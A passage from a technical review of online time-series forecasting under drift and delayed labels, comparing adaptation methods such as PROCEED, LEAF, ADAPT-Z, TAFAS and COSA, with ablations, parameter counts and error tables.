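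This is a reasonable objection to comparing an online method with a model that nobody has retrained for 18 months. A long stream is still useful, because a method that stays accurate for longer needs less retraining, and training data can be scarce, as Zhao and Shen argue. A better test would compare online updates with periodic retraining on all the data seen so far. Splitting the data 60/10/30 makes the frozen model stronger, but the comparison still lacks a periodically retrained model.

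### Adapting without updates

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used the full training period to retune iTransformer and train the adapter for three passes. They then kept updating one version online and froze every weight in the other. The frozen version's correction can still change, because G_t reflects recent errors. The table gives the average reduction in MSE over the 13 datasets relative to the original frozen network.

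| Version | Reduction in MSE |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the features | 2.0% |
| Adapter trained on the full training period, no online updates | 6.7% |
| ADAPT-Z as in the main experiment | 7.4% |
| Adapter trained on the full training period, with online updates | 9.8% |

About two thirds of the best version's gain therefore remains without any online updates. On seven of the 13 datasets, the frozen version beats the standard ADAPT-Z, which trains its adapter on the validation data only. A frozen adapter is attractive in practice because it can't diverge during deployment or forget old patterns.

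Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to learning to adapt, because the network sees both its current input and its recent errors during training. They argue that ordinary training leaves room for this improvement because it shuffles the samples and never shows the network its own previous errors. However, the adapter also adds layers, and the three extra passes give the network more training, so part of the gain may come from a better forecaster rather than from adaptation.

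An ablation on SOFTS supports this more modest interpretation. Removing the gradient input raises the error by 0.6 per cent on average, and removing the features raises it by 2.1 per cent. The gradient input carries the past errors, which would let a frozen network follow a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so they contribute less than the features. Testing a frozen network with the same added layers and extra training but no error input would settle the question.

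### When it pays to extrapolate

The other response to late labels is to estimate how the data or the best weights have been changing and extrapolate that change. Suppose a level rises by g each month, and each month's data give an estimate of the level with noise variance s². Using last month's estimate for this month gives an expected squared error of g² + s². Extending the line through the last two estimates, by doubling the latest and subtracting the one before, removes the error caused by the lag. But it also combines the noise of both estimates, so the expected squared error becomes 5s².

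Extrapolation therefore helps only if the monthly movement g is more than twice the noise s. If the level instead moves in independent random steps with variance q, the last estimate has an error of q + s² and the extrapolation has an error of 2q + 5s², which is always larger. A longer history reduces the noise, but no method can extrapolate movement that has no pattern.

### DDG-DA: forecasting the next data distribution

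*DDG-DA* (2022) describes a method that predicts the next step's data distribution. The method then assigns each past sample a selection probability, chosen so that the samples drawn resemble the predicted distribution, and trains the forecaster on them.

For example, suppose hot days made up 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the past three months, and the method predicts 40 per cent for next month. Hot days make up 20 per cent of the combined history, so the method can double their probability of being selected and cut that of the other days by a quarter.

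*DDG-DA* states that this requires gradual, nonrandom drift, though a case study in the paper shows some success with quicker changes. It also requires the future to resemble a new mixture of the past, because resampling can't create conditions missing from the history. For example, before the factory dropped its Saturday shift, quiet Saturdays occurred only on public holidays, when other customers also used less power.

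Stronger reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. Raising the share of hot days in the weighted data from 20 to 40 per cent cuts it to 80 per cent of the original, while raising the share to 80 per cent cuts it to 31 per cent. If labels arrive H steps late, the method must predict the distribution further ahead.

### LEAF: extrapolating the model

*Learning to Extrapolate and Adjust* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of drift. Macro-drift is a lasting change from one period to the next, such as rising demand from a growing population. Micro-drift is a brief departure within a period, such as a change in demand on a holiday. The paper's method, LEAF, handles the two separately. It generates the weights of the network's last few layers from a latent embedding, which is a short list of numbers.

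1. When a period ends, gradient descent on its data finds the embedding that would have suited it.
2. A small recurrent network reads the best embeddings of the last few periods and predicts the embedding for the next one. This is the extrapolation.
3. For each new input, a learned loss function that needs no labels scores the current forecast. One gradient step on this score changes the embedding for that input only. This is the adjustment.
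4. A decoder turns the adjusted embedding into weights, and the network forecasts.

The extrapolation needs the best embeddings to follow a path that the recurrent network can learn. The adjustment needs unusual days to differ from the days around them in similar ways, which is close to PROCEED's assumption that shifts recur. A holiday, for instance, lowers the load in both summer and winter. The supporting theory covers only linear models and assumes that each sample moves towards or away from its period's average by a common unknown factor.

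LEAF had a 14.4 per cent lower error than the second-best method across five backbones and six streams, but much of this improvement comes from weak backbones. On Load-1, a stream of electricity demand, LEAF reduced the MSE of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, from 1.406 with regular retraining to 0.611. DLinear improved only from 0.624 to 0.604. All five backbones score between 0.60 and 0.68 on that stream with LEAF, so the layers it generates may be producing much of the forecast.

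PatchTST is a harder comparison. The frozen model in this table trained on the first 70 per cent of the stream. Retraining updates the last few layers every period on all data so far, while fine-tuning uses only data from the newest period. All scores are MSE at H = 24.

| Stream | Frozen | Fine-tuning | Retraining | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load-1 | 0.744 | 0.961 | 0.661 | 0.647 |
| Load-2 | 0.672 | 0.854 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
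| Load-3 | 1.892 | 2.734 | 1.800 | 1.923 |
| ETTh2 | 0.725 | 0.689 | 0.721 | 0.675 |
| ETTm1 | 0.643 | 0.887 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| ECL, 12 clients | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.113 | 0.115 |

With PatchTST, LEAF beats retraining on two streams, ties on one and loses on three, where it also loses to the frozen model. Fine-tuning on the newest period is worse than freezing on five of the six streams, which fits the earlier evidence that recent errors alone are a poor guide. With DLinear, LEAF beats retraining on all six. The ADAPT-Z experiments lack this kind of retraining baseline.

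An ablation on Load-1 and ETTm1 tests the two stages separately. With PatchTST, adding the adjustment to a plain average of recent embeddings lowers the error by 16 per cent on Load-1 and 10 per cent on ETTm1. With the adjustment already in place, replacing the plain average with the extrapolated one lowers the error by 5 and 2 per cent. With DLinear, the extrapolation lowers the error more, by 8 and 9 per cent.

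In LEAF, labels arrive all at once at the end of each period, unlike in the delay setting studied so far. On ETTh2 a period lasts 288 hours, and the targets of its last 23 forecasts run into the next period. Unless the evaluation holds those samples back, about the first 23 forecasts of the new period use weights fitted partly to the values they are meant to predict. The larger problem is that by the end of a period, the newest labels used to fit the weights are 12 days old, although labels only one day old are available with H = 24.

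## Overfitting in the adaptation modules

PROCEED, Unmix Drift, ADAPT-Z and DSOF each add trainable parts to a forecaster, such as encoders, generators, adapters or a student network. These parts overfit when they learn peculiarities of their training data that don't recur. The risk is high because the added parts can have hundreds of thousands of weights, while even a long stream supplies few independent examples to train them on.

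### Few independent examples

An online learner gets one new complete sample per step, and neighbouring samples overlap almost entirely. With PatchTST's lookback of 512 and H = 24, two consecutive samples share 511 of 512 input values and 23 of 24 target values. Averaging neighbouring samples therefore removes little noise. If the noise in each hourly value is independent, averaging the mean errors of the 24 newest samples cuts the noise variance by only a third, whereas averaging 24 samples with no shared values would cut it by 96 per cent.

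ADAPT-Z averages its gradient over 24 forecasts to make it steadier. Huang and colleagues tried other batch sizes and found that the MSE changed only at about the fourth decimal place, and no size was best everywhere. Overlap between the forecasts' targets may explain this at H = 24 and H = 48, but not at H = 1, where the targets don't overlap.

A module that learns from shifts has even fewer examples. PROCEED averages its features over all channels, so each time step provides one shift, whether the stream has 7 channels or 862. The table shows the number of samples in the training data, which is the first fifth of each benchmark stream, for L = 512 and H = 24.

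| Stream | Training steps | Training samples | Samples that share no values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 3,484 | 2,949 | 6 |
| ETTm1 | 13,936 | 13,401 | 26 |
| Weather | 10,539 | 10,004 | 19 |
| ECL | 5,260 | 4,725 | 9 |
| Traffic | 3,508 | 2,973 | 6 |

The last column is a conservative count, because windows that overlap by half still differ. But ETTh2's training data covers only 145 days, so it can't contain a full yearly cycle, no matter how many samples one takes from it.

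### The parameter arithmetic

The simplest module would map the shift directly to a change in every weight. With 100 numbers describing the shift and a million weights, this takes 100 million parameters. Zhao and Shen rejected the design because it would be hard to train and use a lot of memory.

PROCEED's generator instead passes the shift through a narrow bottleneck and outputs one multiplier for each input and each output of a layer. This reduces the generator's parameter count from O(ℒ · d_c · d_in · d_out) to O(r(ℒ + d_c + d_in + d_out)), where ℒ is the number of layers, d_c is the length of the shift list, d_in and d_out are a layer's numbers of inputs and outputs, and r is the width of the bottleneck. The next table shows the reduction for four layers of 512 inputs and 512 outputs, which hold about a million weights, with d_c = 100 and r = 32.

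| Design | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct map to every weight | 4 × 100 × 512 × 512 | 104,857,600 |
| Bottleneck, separate matrices for each layer | 4 × 32 × (1 + 100 + 512 + 512) | 144,000 |
| Bottleneck, matrices shared by all four layers | 32 × (4 + 100 + 512 + 512) | 36,096 |

The bottleneck removes more than 99.8 per cent of the generator's parameters, and sharing removes three quarters of the rest. After both reductions, the generator has less than a third as many weights as PROCEED's two encoders, which have about 125,000 with the same d_c, L = 512 and H = 24.

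Together these parts have about 161,000 parameters. ETTh2's training stretch contains 20,804 distinct target values (2,972 steps times seven channels), so the module has nearly eight parameters for each value it could learn from. Neural networks often work well with more parameters than data, so the ratio shows only that overfitting is a risk. Li and colleagues count between 430,000 and 730,000 added parameters for PROCEED in three actual set-ups.

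### Noise and unfamiliar shifts

Too few examples can cause two problems. One is fitting noise. If a storm cuts power to part of the city for an hour on Wednesday, the forecast for that hour will be far too high. A gradient step on that error then lowers Thursday's forecast for the same hour, even though the storm has passed. This can happen to any weights trained online.

The other problem is that a shift unlike any in the training data, such as the factory's first quiet Saturday morning, can mislead even a frozen module that has fitted no noise.

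Huang and colleagues use an error bound as a conceptual argument that noise grows with the number of parameters. Over T steps, one term of the bound is Tγ(G + λ)/2, where γ is the learning rate, G is an upper limit on the squared size of the gradient, and λ is the sum of the gradient's noise variances over all updated parameters. Lowering the learning rate shrinks this term but raises another, RV/γ, where R is the radius of the permitted region and V is the path length. This second term reflects how slowly the model follows changing conditions. At the best learning rate, the two terms add up to √(2RVT(G + λ)). Quadrupling the gradient noise can therefore increase the bound by up to a factor of two, even when the learning rate is retuned.

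PROCEED's formula limits the damage from unfamiliar shifts. It passes the shift through a sigmoid, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so even a very large shift can't push a multiplier beyond a fixed range. In the earlier 2-by-2 example, the multiplier on the first input stays between 1 and 1.4. The multipliers may still be wrong within that range, and errors compound across layers.

### What PROCEED's ablations show

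Zhao and Shen changed one part of PROCEED at a time. The table gives the change in MSE, averaged over the five streams and three horizons, and the change in the number of parameters.

| Variant | Parameters | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate generator matrices for each layer | more | +1.9% | +0.4% |
| Current concept as input instead of the shift | fewer | +6.5% | +1.2% |
| One encoder for both windows | fewer | +7.8% | +1.7% |
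| One learned weight per channel instead of an average | slightly more | +3.9% | +3.6% |
| Learned linear mix of all channels | many more | +5.1% | +2.1% |

Using separate matrices instead of shared ones tests the effect of generator size most directly. It raised the error slightly but consistently, with increases on nine of the ten pairs of stream and backbone and no change on the tenth. The whole effect is smaller, though, than the 4.2 per cent difference for PatchTST between the original PROCEED results and the re-run by Li and colleagues. Sharing is sensible because it saves parameters with no visible loss of accuracy, but these results don't show that a larger generator overfits badly.

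Feeding the generator the current concept instead of the shift increases the error more, which Zhao and Shen attribute to unfamiliar concepts. With PatchTST on ETTh2, this variant has an error of 4.194, compared with 3.765 for gradient descent with no added module. Double counting could also explain the result. Once gradient steps have fitted the backbone to summer, a generator that responds to summer conditions would correct for summer a second time. The shift would be close to zero by then, so a generator fed the shift would add much less.

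The single-encoder variant does worse than the full method, although it has about half the encoder weights and receives the same L + H observations. Zhao and Shen suggest that the older lookback window contains little information about the values that followed it, but the variant still receives those values in the current window. Zhao and Shen also suggest that the reference should carry only a little information about the newest sample, because gradient descent has fitted the backbone to it only loosely, while the current concept should carry everything. This difference requires two encoders.

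The channel ablations are the most informative about the role of parameter count. With PatchTST on ECL, a learned linear mix of the 321 clients raises the error from 4.732 to 5.661, above the frozen model's 5.064. At d_c = 100 this mix has 3.2 million weights. But giving each client one learned weight adds only 321 parameters, and the error still rises to 5.435. With iTransformer on ECL, the 321-parameter version has a higher error than the full mix (5.260 against 4.944). On Traffic, the full mix has 8.6 million weights but raises PatchTST's error by only 2 per cent.

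The harm therefore depends more on the data stream than on the number of parameters. ECL contains extreme standardised values, and a likely reason for the failure is that a learned weight lets a few clients with erratic readings dominate the shift. A plain average limits each client's share to 1/321.

### Does size explain OneNet's fall?

Zhao and Shen attribute OneNet's drop in the ranking under delayed feedback to its many parameters, since its official version runs two FSNets in parallel and updates all its parameters on one sample.

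On ECL at H = 24, OneNet built on TCN has a mean absolute error of 0.767, nearly twice that of gradient descent on a plain TCN (0.401) and higher than that of a frozen TCN (0.659). But its mean squared error is 83 per cent lower than the frozen model's. Online updating removed the very large errors but made ordinary forecasts worse, as one would expect from a network that fits the noise in its newest sample.

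Other results are harder to explain by model size. PatchTST, which Zhao and Shen name as an example of a forecaster with around a million parameters, updates all of them on one sample per step, yet it has the lowest error under delay in every case. It gets more data from that sample because it forecasts each channel separately with the same weights. One time step of ECL supplies 321 examples to PatchTST but only one to a TCN that mixes the clients.

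OneNet's results with other backbones also depend on the channels. Paired with PatchTST, it beats gradient descent at all three horizons on ECL and Traffic, the two streams with hundreds of channels, and loses at all three on ETTh2, ETTm1 and Weather. Paired with iTransformer, which already relates the channels to one another, it loses in 11 of 15 cases. The second network seems to help when it adds cross-channel information that the first one lacks.

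Fentazi and colleagues say the methods in OneNet's own delayed test collapse, but OneNet's average error there was still less than half that of the smaller plain TCN. OneNet's size may contribute to its poor results, but none of these tests varies its size while holding the rest constant.

### A larger module with lower error

Unmix Drift compares the current window with the newest complete sample component by component. It has a lower error than PROCEED in 44 of 45 settings. Li and colleagues report parameter counts for three of the 45 settings, all at H = 24, and Unmix Drift has more parameters than PROCEED in each.

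| Setting | PROCEED, added parameters | Unmix Drift, added parameters | PROCEED, MSE | Unmix Drift, MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer, ECL | 0.73 million | 1.14 million | 3.863 | 3.872 |
| iTransformer, Traffic | 0.64 million | 3.53 million | 0.329 | 0.327 |
| PatchTST, ECL | 0.43 million | 0.84 million | 3.935 | 3.917 |

In these three settings the two methods are within 1 per cent of each other, and the first row is the one case where PROCEED wins. The extra parameters did no harm but brought little benefit. Their number appears to grow with the square of the number of channels. Unmix Drift has 0.41 million more parameters than PROCEED on ECL and 2.89 million more on Traffic, a sevenfold increase for 2.7 times as many channels. By that rule, it would add only a few hundred parameters on ETTh2, which has seven channels. Its average gain over PROCEED is largest there (4.2 per cent),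 so that gain must come from something other than model size.

Li and colleagues tested this with a control called GatedGlobal. Like PROCEED, it compares a single global summary of the two windows, but it has a learned gate and as much capacity to adapt the backbone as Unmix Drift. Over six settings, Unmix Drift's error was on average 7.1 per cent lower than the control's. The control beat PROCEED in two settings, tied in one and lost in three, so extra capacity alone did not reliably help or hurt.

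Four of those six settings are on ETTh2, and the largest gap is with PatchTST at H = 96, where the control scores 7.340 and Unmix Drift 6.032. Gradient descent without any module scores 5.770 there, so both modules increase the error, and Unmix Drift increases it less. The control has no decomposition module, so it can't have gone through the training stage that refines one. Skipping that stage raises Unmix Drift's error by 3.4 per cent with iTransformer and 9.0 per cent with PatchTST, which could account for part of the gap.

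Another ablation changes the design of Unmix Drift without changing its size. Unmix Drift normally measures how strongly a component has changed, then converts the responses into shares. Reversing this order raised the error in all six settings tested, by an average of 9.7 per cent excluding the worst case.

### More components and joint training

Other results from Li and colleagues do suggest a limit on complexity. Unmix Drift did best with two components in all three settings tested. The single-component result isn't evidence about capacity, because one component always has a share of 1, so its change in share is always zero and the generator receives no signal. The versions with 4, 8 and 16 components do receive a signal and have more freedom than the version with two, but they did worse. Overfitting is a plausible reason, although three settings are few.

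The order of training matters more. After training everything on the first fifth of the stream, Unmix Drift refines its modules one at a time on the validation stream, first the encoders, then the decomposition and finally the generator. Training them together instead raised the error by 2.8 per cent with iTransformer and 7.0 per cent with PatchTST. With PatchTST, the jointly trained version did worse on four of the five streams than gradient descent with no module.

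Li and colleagues explain that in joint training, the generator has to learn from a signal whose meaning keeps changing as the earlier modules change. Staging may also limit capacity, because only one module at a time can adjust to ETTh2's validation stream, which has 871 hourly steps, or about five weeks of data. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, and the joint version also minimises a different combined loss.

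### Safeguards and their costs

PROCEED uses a low-rank bottleneck, so about 30 numbers determine all of a layer's multipliers. Rescaling inputs and outputs limits flexibility because it can't change each weight independently. Unmix Drift allows more varied changes by generating several sets of multipliers per layer and adding up their products. Small modules can still be unstable, because even linear correctors can diverge when they train by gradient descent.

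Small modules also did better in most tests of DSOF's student network. When Lau and colleagues replaced the small student with a full FSNet or PatchTST, the small one had the lowest error in 8 of 12 combinations. With a PatchTST teacher on ECL at H = 48, its error was 6.113, against 10.52 with an FSNet student and 53.55 with a PatchTST student. On Traffic, a larger student had the lowest error in three of four combinations, so the small one is somewhat less accurate when the data are regular.

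**Weight sharing.** Layers of the same type share the learned patterns they use to respond to a shift, but each layer has its own bias list. In the ablation above, this sharing did not reduce accuracy.

**Zero initialization.** PROCEED's last generator matrix starts at zero, so training begins with the plain backbone and moves away from it only where this lowers the error. The zero matrix also blocks the encoders' gradient in the first update, but this delay is negligible because they start to learn in the next one. Zero initialization protects against overfitting only at the start of training, since nothing in the loss pulls the multipliers back towards 1 later.

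PROCEED creates synthetic shifts by shuffling training samples. ETTh2's 2,949 samples allow 8.7 million ordered pairs, but the samples overlap, and six windows without shared values allow only 30. Shuffling also can't produce conditions that never occurred in the training data. PROCEED compares each sample with a batch average, which makes the pairs even less distinct. The module also trains on jumps, such as from June to January, that never happen within 24 hours. The versions of ADAPT-Z that train on the full history instead use errors from the previous batch, so their shifts are realistic but less varied.

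**Freezing the module online.** Freezing keeps a module from fitting noise in new samples, but it also keeps the module from learning new kinds of shift. Huang and colleagues compared frozen and updated adapters on 13 datasets. On 11 of them, freezing lowered the error slightly or raised it by less than 2.5 per cent. On the other two, ETTm1 and solar power, it raised the error by 8 and 29 per cent.

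Updating a module online is not always harmful. With SOFTS as the backbone, an adapter that learned only from delayed labels during deployment still beat the unadapted model. But the learning rate has to be low. The best rates were mostly between 0.00005 and 0.0003, and errors rose sharply around 0.005, the largest rate tried. The adapter's position also matters. Huang and colleagues compared eight places to attach it in iTransformer, and places with steadier gradients tended to give lower errors. The correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of dataset and horizon, between 0.41 and 0.69, although each correlation rests on only eight data points.

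DSOF uses replay, training on samples drawn at random from a buffer of recent ones. These samples share fewer values than consecutive samples do. If noise is independent, as assumed before, then with a buffer of 300 and H = 24, averaging the 32 newest samples leaves 56 per cent of a single sample's noise variance, while averaging 32 random samples from the buffer leaves 10 per cent. However, the random samples are older. On an hourly stream, their forecast origins lie a week back on average, compared with about a day and a half for the 32 newest.

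The same calculation suggests that small replay batches should do nearly as well as large ones, and the errors Lau and colleagues report at H = 24 are consistent with this.

| Replay batch | Noise variance left | DLinear, ECL | PatchTST, ECL | PatchTST, ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19% | 4.803 | 5.275 | 1.884 |
| 16 | 13% | 4.771 | 5.109 | 1.872 |
| 32 | 10% | 4.737 | 5.169 | 1.925 |
| 64 | 9% | 4.758 | 5.150 | 1.976 |

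Replay is also the slowest part of DSOF. With DLinear on ECL, an update takes 28 milliseconds with replay alone and 8 with the fast stream alone. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend batches of 8 or 16.

Extra replay can cause overfitting. With PatchTST at H = 48, raising the number of replay updates from one to three per new observation increased the error from 6.113 to 7.152 on ECL and from 3.905 to 4.438 on ETTh2. DLinear's error on ECL fell slightly, from 6.210 to 6.085. At H = 24, the extra updates reduced PatchTST's error on ETTh2 from 1.979 to 1.803 but did not help on ECL, so the best amount of replay depends on the network, the stream and the horizon.

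## Correcting a frozen model, and a test of such methods under delay

During deployment, PROCEED and Unmix Drift keep their added modules fixed and continue to train the backbone. The methods in this section instead freeze the backbone and train a small module, the corrector, online from late labels. Researchers usually call this test-time adaptation.

Online updates can't damage what a frozen backbone learned in training, and switching off the corrector restores the original model. A corrector that changes only the output also works when the operator can't alter the backbone, for example because a supplier runs it. But the corrector still learns from labels that are at least H steps old, unless it uses partly observed targets.

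### TAFAS

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, introduced TAFAS (they are not the group behind RevIN). It places one correction module before the backbone and one after it. For a single channel with input window x, the input module computes

x + tanh(α) · (Wx + b)

where W is an L × L table of weights, b is a list of offsets and the gate α sets how much of the correction to apply. The output module does the same to the forecast with an H × H table. W and b start at zero, so the first forecasts are those of the frozen model. TAFAS then repeats four steps.

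1. A Fourier transform of the current lookback window finds the channel with the strongest signal and the length p of its main cycle.
2. TAFAS issues forecasts for the next p steps without learning, and groups these p + 1 windows.
3. It then takes a gradient step on two errors. One is the error of the group's first forecast on its p known values. The other is the error of the latest earlier group whose targets are complete.
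4. It recomputes the group's forecasts with the updated modules and replaces the values for time steps that have not yet occurred.

With hourly load, L = 96 and H = 96, a daily cycle gives p = 24, and the first update uses 24 of the 96 target values. With H = 24, the 24 known values are the whole target, so waiting for a full cycle means that partial labels no longer allow an earlier update. TAFAS then could not start adapting to the factory's first quiet Saturday until midnight.

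The fourth step is useful to an operator who can act on a revised forecast. But the revision uses values observed after the original forecast origin, so scoring it as if it were made at that origin gives TAFAS an unfair advantage over a frozen model, which never revises its forecasts.

The reported gains grow with the horizon. On ETTh1, another hourly electricity-transformer stream, TAFAS lowers iTransformer's MSE from 0.444 to 0.438 at H = 96 and from 0.786 to 0.704 at H = 720. TAFAS corrects each channel separately. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lets the corrections interact across channels, which lowers TAFAS's error with DLinear by a further 4.5 per cent on average.

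### PETSA

At H = 720, one channel's output table in TAFAS has 518,400 weights. *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues, 2025) introduces PETSA, which keeps the TAFAS schedule but uses smaller modules.

1. It writes each table as the product of two thin tables, which cuts the number of parameters by up to a factor of 33.
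2. It makes the gate depend on the values being corrected, by applying tanh to α times the input and multiplying the result by the thin tables.
3. It trains on partly known and complete targets, as TAFAS does, but with a different loss. One part is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 0.5 and linear above, so a single huge miss has less influence. Another part compares the frequencies in the forecast and the outcome, and a third compares the correlations, means and variances of short segments.

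PETSA had the best MSE 127 times and TAFAS 88 times, with ties counted for both. The margins are small. For iTransformer on ETTh1, the two differ by less than 1 per cent at every horizon. PETSA's saving in parameters is clearer than its gain in accuracy.

### COSA

Im and Kwon (2026), in *COSA*, drop the input module. COSA corrects the forecast in four steps.

1. The frozen model issues its forecast Y.
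2. COSA joins Y to a short context list C, which holds averages of recently observed values, and outputs Y + tanh(g) · (W[Y, C] + b). The context tells the corrector the current level of the series.
3. The true values arrive.
4. After collecting a batch of B forecasts with their outcomes, COSA takes a few gradient steps on W, b and g. It halves the learning rate when the loss jumps, raises it by 10 per cent when the loss falls steadily, and resets it for the next batch.

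Dropping the input module seems to make little difference to the error. In *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), which proposes corrections in the frequency domain, removing the module from TAFAS changes the error by less than 0.3 per cent at every horizon on ETTh1 with iTransformer. The frequency-domain method's error is mostly within 1.5 per cent of TAFAS's on ETTh1, but it is 4 per cent worse with PatchTST at H = 720.

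Im and Kwon report that COSA lowers the error of frozen models by 14 to 17 per cent on average, with the largest gains at long horizons. Some of those gains are hard to explain without a leak. On Weather, the error of the frozen iTransformer rises from 0.280 at H = 336 to 0.357 at H = 720, as expected when the forecast extends from two days to five. With COSA, the error falls slightly, from 0.2503 to 0.2480. On the Exchange stream at H = 720, COSA cuts the error from 0.854 to 0.342, although currency rates are known to be hard to predict from their past.

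The printed loss adds to the suspicion because it sums the errors of the B forecasts issued just before time t over their full horizons. With B = 48 and H = 720, fewer than 50 of each forecast's 720 target values have been observed by time t. However, Fentazi and colleagues, who ran the released code, describe its protocol as leakage-free, and their modified copy behaves identically to the original at a delay of exactly H. The formula and the code may differ, so the long-horizon results need an independent run before anyone relies on them.

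### DynaTTA

TAFAS uses the same learning rate in calm periods and after a sudden change. DynaTTA, which Grover and Etemad (2025) introduced in *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting*, extends TAFAS by making the rate depend on how much conditions have changed. *RG-TTA* (2026) describes how DynaTTA sets the rate.

1. It measures how unusual the latest forecast error is, in standard deviations.
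2. It compares the network's internal features for the current input with two stored sets, one recent and one representative of the longer history.
3. It passes the three measurements through a sigmoid to get a learning rate, and smooths the rate over time.

DynaTTA also uses the estimated shift to control the gate. The feature distances need no labels, so the method can raise its learning rate as soon as the inputs change, but the gradient still comes from late labels.

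The smoothing takes time to settle. In a test with only ten batches per run, the rate stayed below an ordinary fixed rate for the first five or six batches. Im and Kwon also had trouble reproducing DynaTTA's results from the official code.

### ELF: solving for the corrector directly

A formula gives the best weights for a linear model trained on squared error, so the model needs no gradient steps or learning rate. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025) use this in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* to correct foundation models, which are large forecasters trained on many datasets and applied to new series without further training. They first called the method AdapTS and later ELF.

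ELF runs a second, linear forecaster beside the frozen model and refits it every 200 steps. It converts past windows and targets to frequencies and discards the highest ones. It then computes the weights

W = (X*X + κI)⁻¹ X*Y

where X and Y hold all windows and targets seen so far, X* is the conjugate transpose of X, I is the identity matrix and κ is a small penalty on large weights. The Woodbury identity, a rule for updating an inverse when a few rows arrive, replaces the inversion of a matrix whose size follows the lookback length (520) with that of a 200 × 200 one.

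The final forecast is a weighted average:

w · (frozen forecast) + (1 − w) · (linear forecast)

ELF sets w with OneNet's exponential rule, which lowers a forecaster's weight as its errors add up. A slow version of w uses all past errors, and a fast version uses only those from the last few updates. A third weight, set by the same rule, blends the two according to which has worked better.

With the right learning rate, an exponentially weighted combination of two forecasters has an average loss at most L_max · √(ln 2 / (2T)) above that of the better forecaster, after T updates with losses no larger than L_max. On a stream as long as ETTh2, updating every 200 steps gives 87 updates, so the gap is at most 6 per cent of L_max. This bound assumes that each loss arrives before the next update. ELF nearly meets this condition at H = 30 and H = 96 because it updates so rarely.

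Because updates are rare, ELF relies on old data. At H = 336, the newest complete sample is between 336 and 535 steps old, which is up to 22 days on an hourly stream. ELF still lowered the error of five foundation models in all 129 combinations of model, dataset and horizon. The reductions range from 0.1 per cent (VisionTS on ETTh2) to 52 per cent (TimesFM on Weather). The error here is absolute error relative to a simple seasonal forecast.

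Following drift probably accounts for only a small part of this improvement. The foundation models never trained on most of these series, so a linear model fitted to the series itself can improve their forecasts considerably. In the example that Lee and colleagues plot, the frozen model's weight falls over time for most channels as the linear forecaster sees more data. An update adds 0.38 seconds on two processors, and the method was about 2,500 times faster than fine-tuning one of the foundation models online.

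### A bank of least-squares filters

Fentazi and colleagues built an even smaller corrector using recursive least squares, the method whose best memory length they measured at different delays. Each combination of channel and horizon step has its own filter. The filter's input x contains four numbers: the frozen forecast, the constant 1, the latest observation and the value at the same time on the previous day. The last two are relative to the past day's average. The corrected forecast is wᵀx, where the weights w start at (1, 0, 0, 0), so the filter initially returns the frozen forecast.

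When a label y arrives, the filter computes

g = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

w ← w + g (y − wᵀx)

P ← (P − g xᵀP) / λ

The error y − wᵀx is the old label minus the prediction from the current weights. The gain g sets how far each weight moves in response. P is a 4 × 4 matrix that records the remaining uncertainty about each combination of weights, so poorly known weights move further. The forgetting factor λ reduces the influence of older samples. With the constant as the only input, g settles at 1 − λ, and the filter becomes the running average of past errors from the earlier sections.

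Controlling the step size separately in each input direction matters. On ETTh2 with DLinear at honest delays, a gradient corrector with the same four inputs and a single step size, scaled to the size of the inputs, had errors between 8.7 and 103. A least-squares filter with λ = 0.999 had an error of 1.17 at d = 24, compared with 1.29 for the frozen model.

Dividing by λ can also cause trouble when an input stays near zero. The filter then gets almost no information about that input's weight, and the weight's diagonal entry in P grows at every step. With λ = 0.99 it grows about 23,000-fold in 1,000 steps, and the next unusual value causes a very large update. Fentazi and colleagues therefore cap the average diagonal entry of P at 10. On Electricity with DLinear, a single filter has an error of 5.96 with the cap and 53 million without it.

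No single λ suits every stream, so the bank runs six filters with memories ranging from 100 steps to unlimited. It adds the frozen forecast as a seventh candidate and outputs the median. If the seven forecasts for an hour are 498, 500, 501, 502, 505, 530 and 9,000 megawatts, the bank forecasts 502.

### How the audit worked

Fentazi and colleagues then tested TAFAS, PETSA, COSA and DynaTTA under delay. They used the released code and its training recipe, with PatchTST as the backbone. They kept the lookback of 96, the horizon of 24 and the label delay d from their tests of simple correctors, and set d to 24, 48 and 96. For methods that learn from partly observed targets, they shortened the observed part by the extra delay.

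The test uses five streams: ETTm1, ETTh2, Weather, Electricity and Traffic. Each is split into 25 per cent for training, 5 for validation and 70 for testing. Every method forecasts at every step. There are three checkpoints (sets of trained weights) for each ETT stream and one for each of the others. PETSA and DynaTTA ran at the longer delays on only one of the three ETT checkpoints.

They used a block bootstrap to judge whether a difference between two methods could be chance. They resampled the difference in the methods' errors at each step 500 times, in two-day blocks, and called it significant if the middle 95 per cent of the resampled averages excluded zero. Resampling in blocks helps account for the relation between neighbouring errors, but episodes longer than two days could still make the intervals too narrow.

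The table gives the MSE at d = 24. The ELF row is for the researchers' own simplified version. It works on raw values, learns from every released label, and weights the linear and frozen forecasts by the inverse of their recent errors. It was too slow for the two widest streams.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
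| Repeat the previous day | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | – |
| ELF-style mix | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | – | – |
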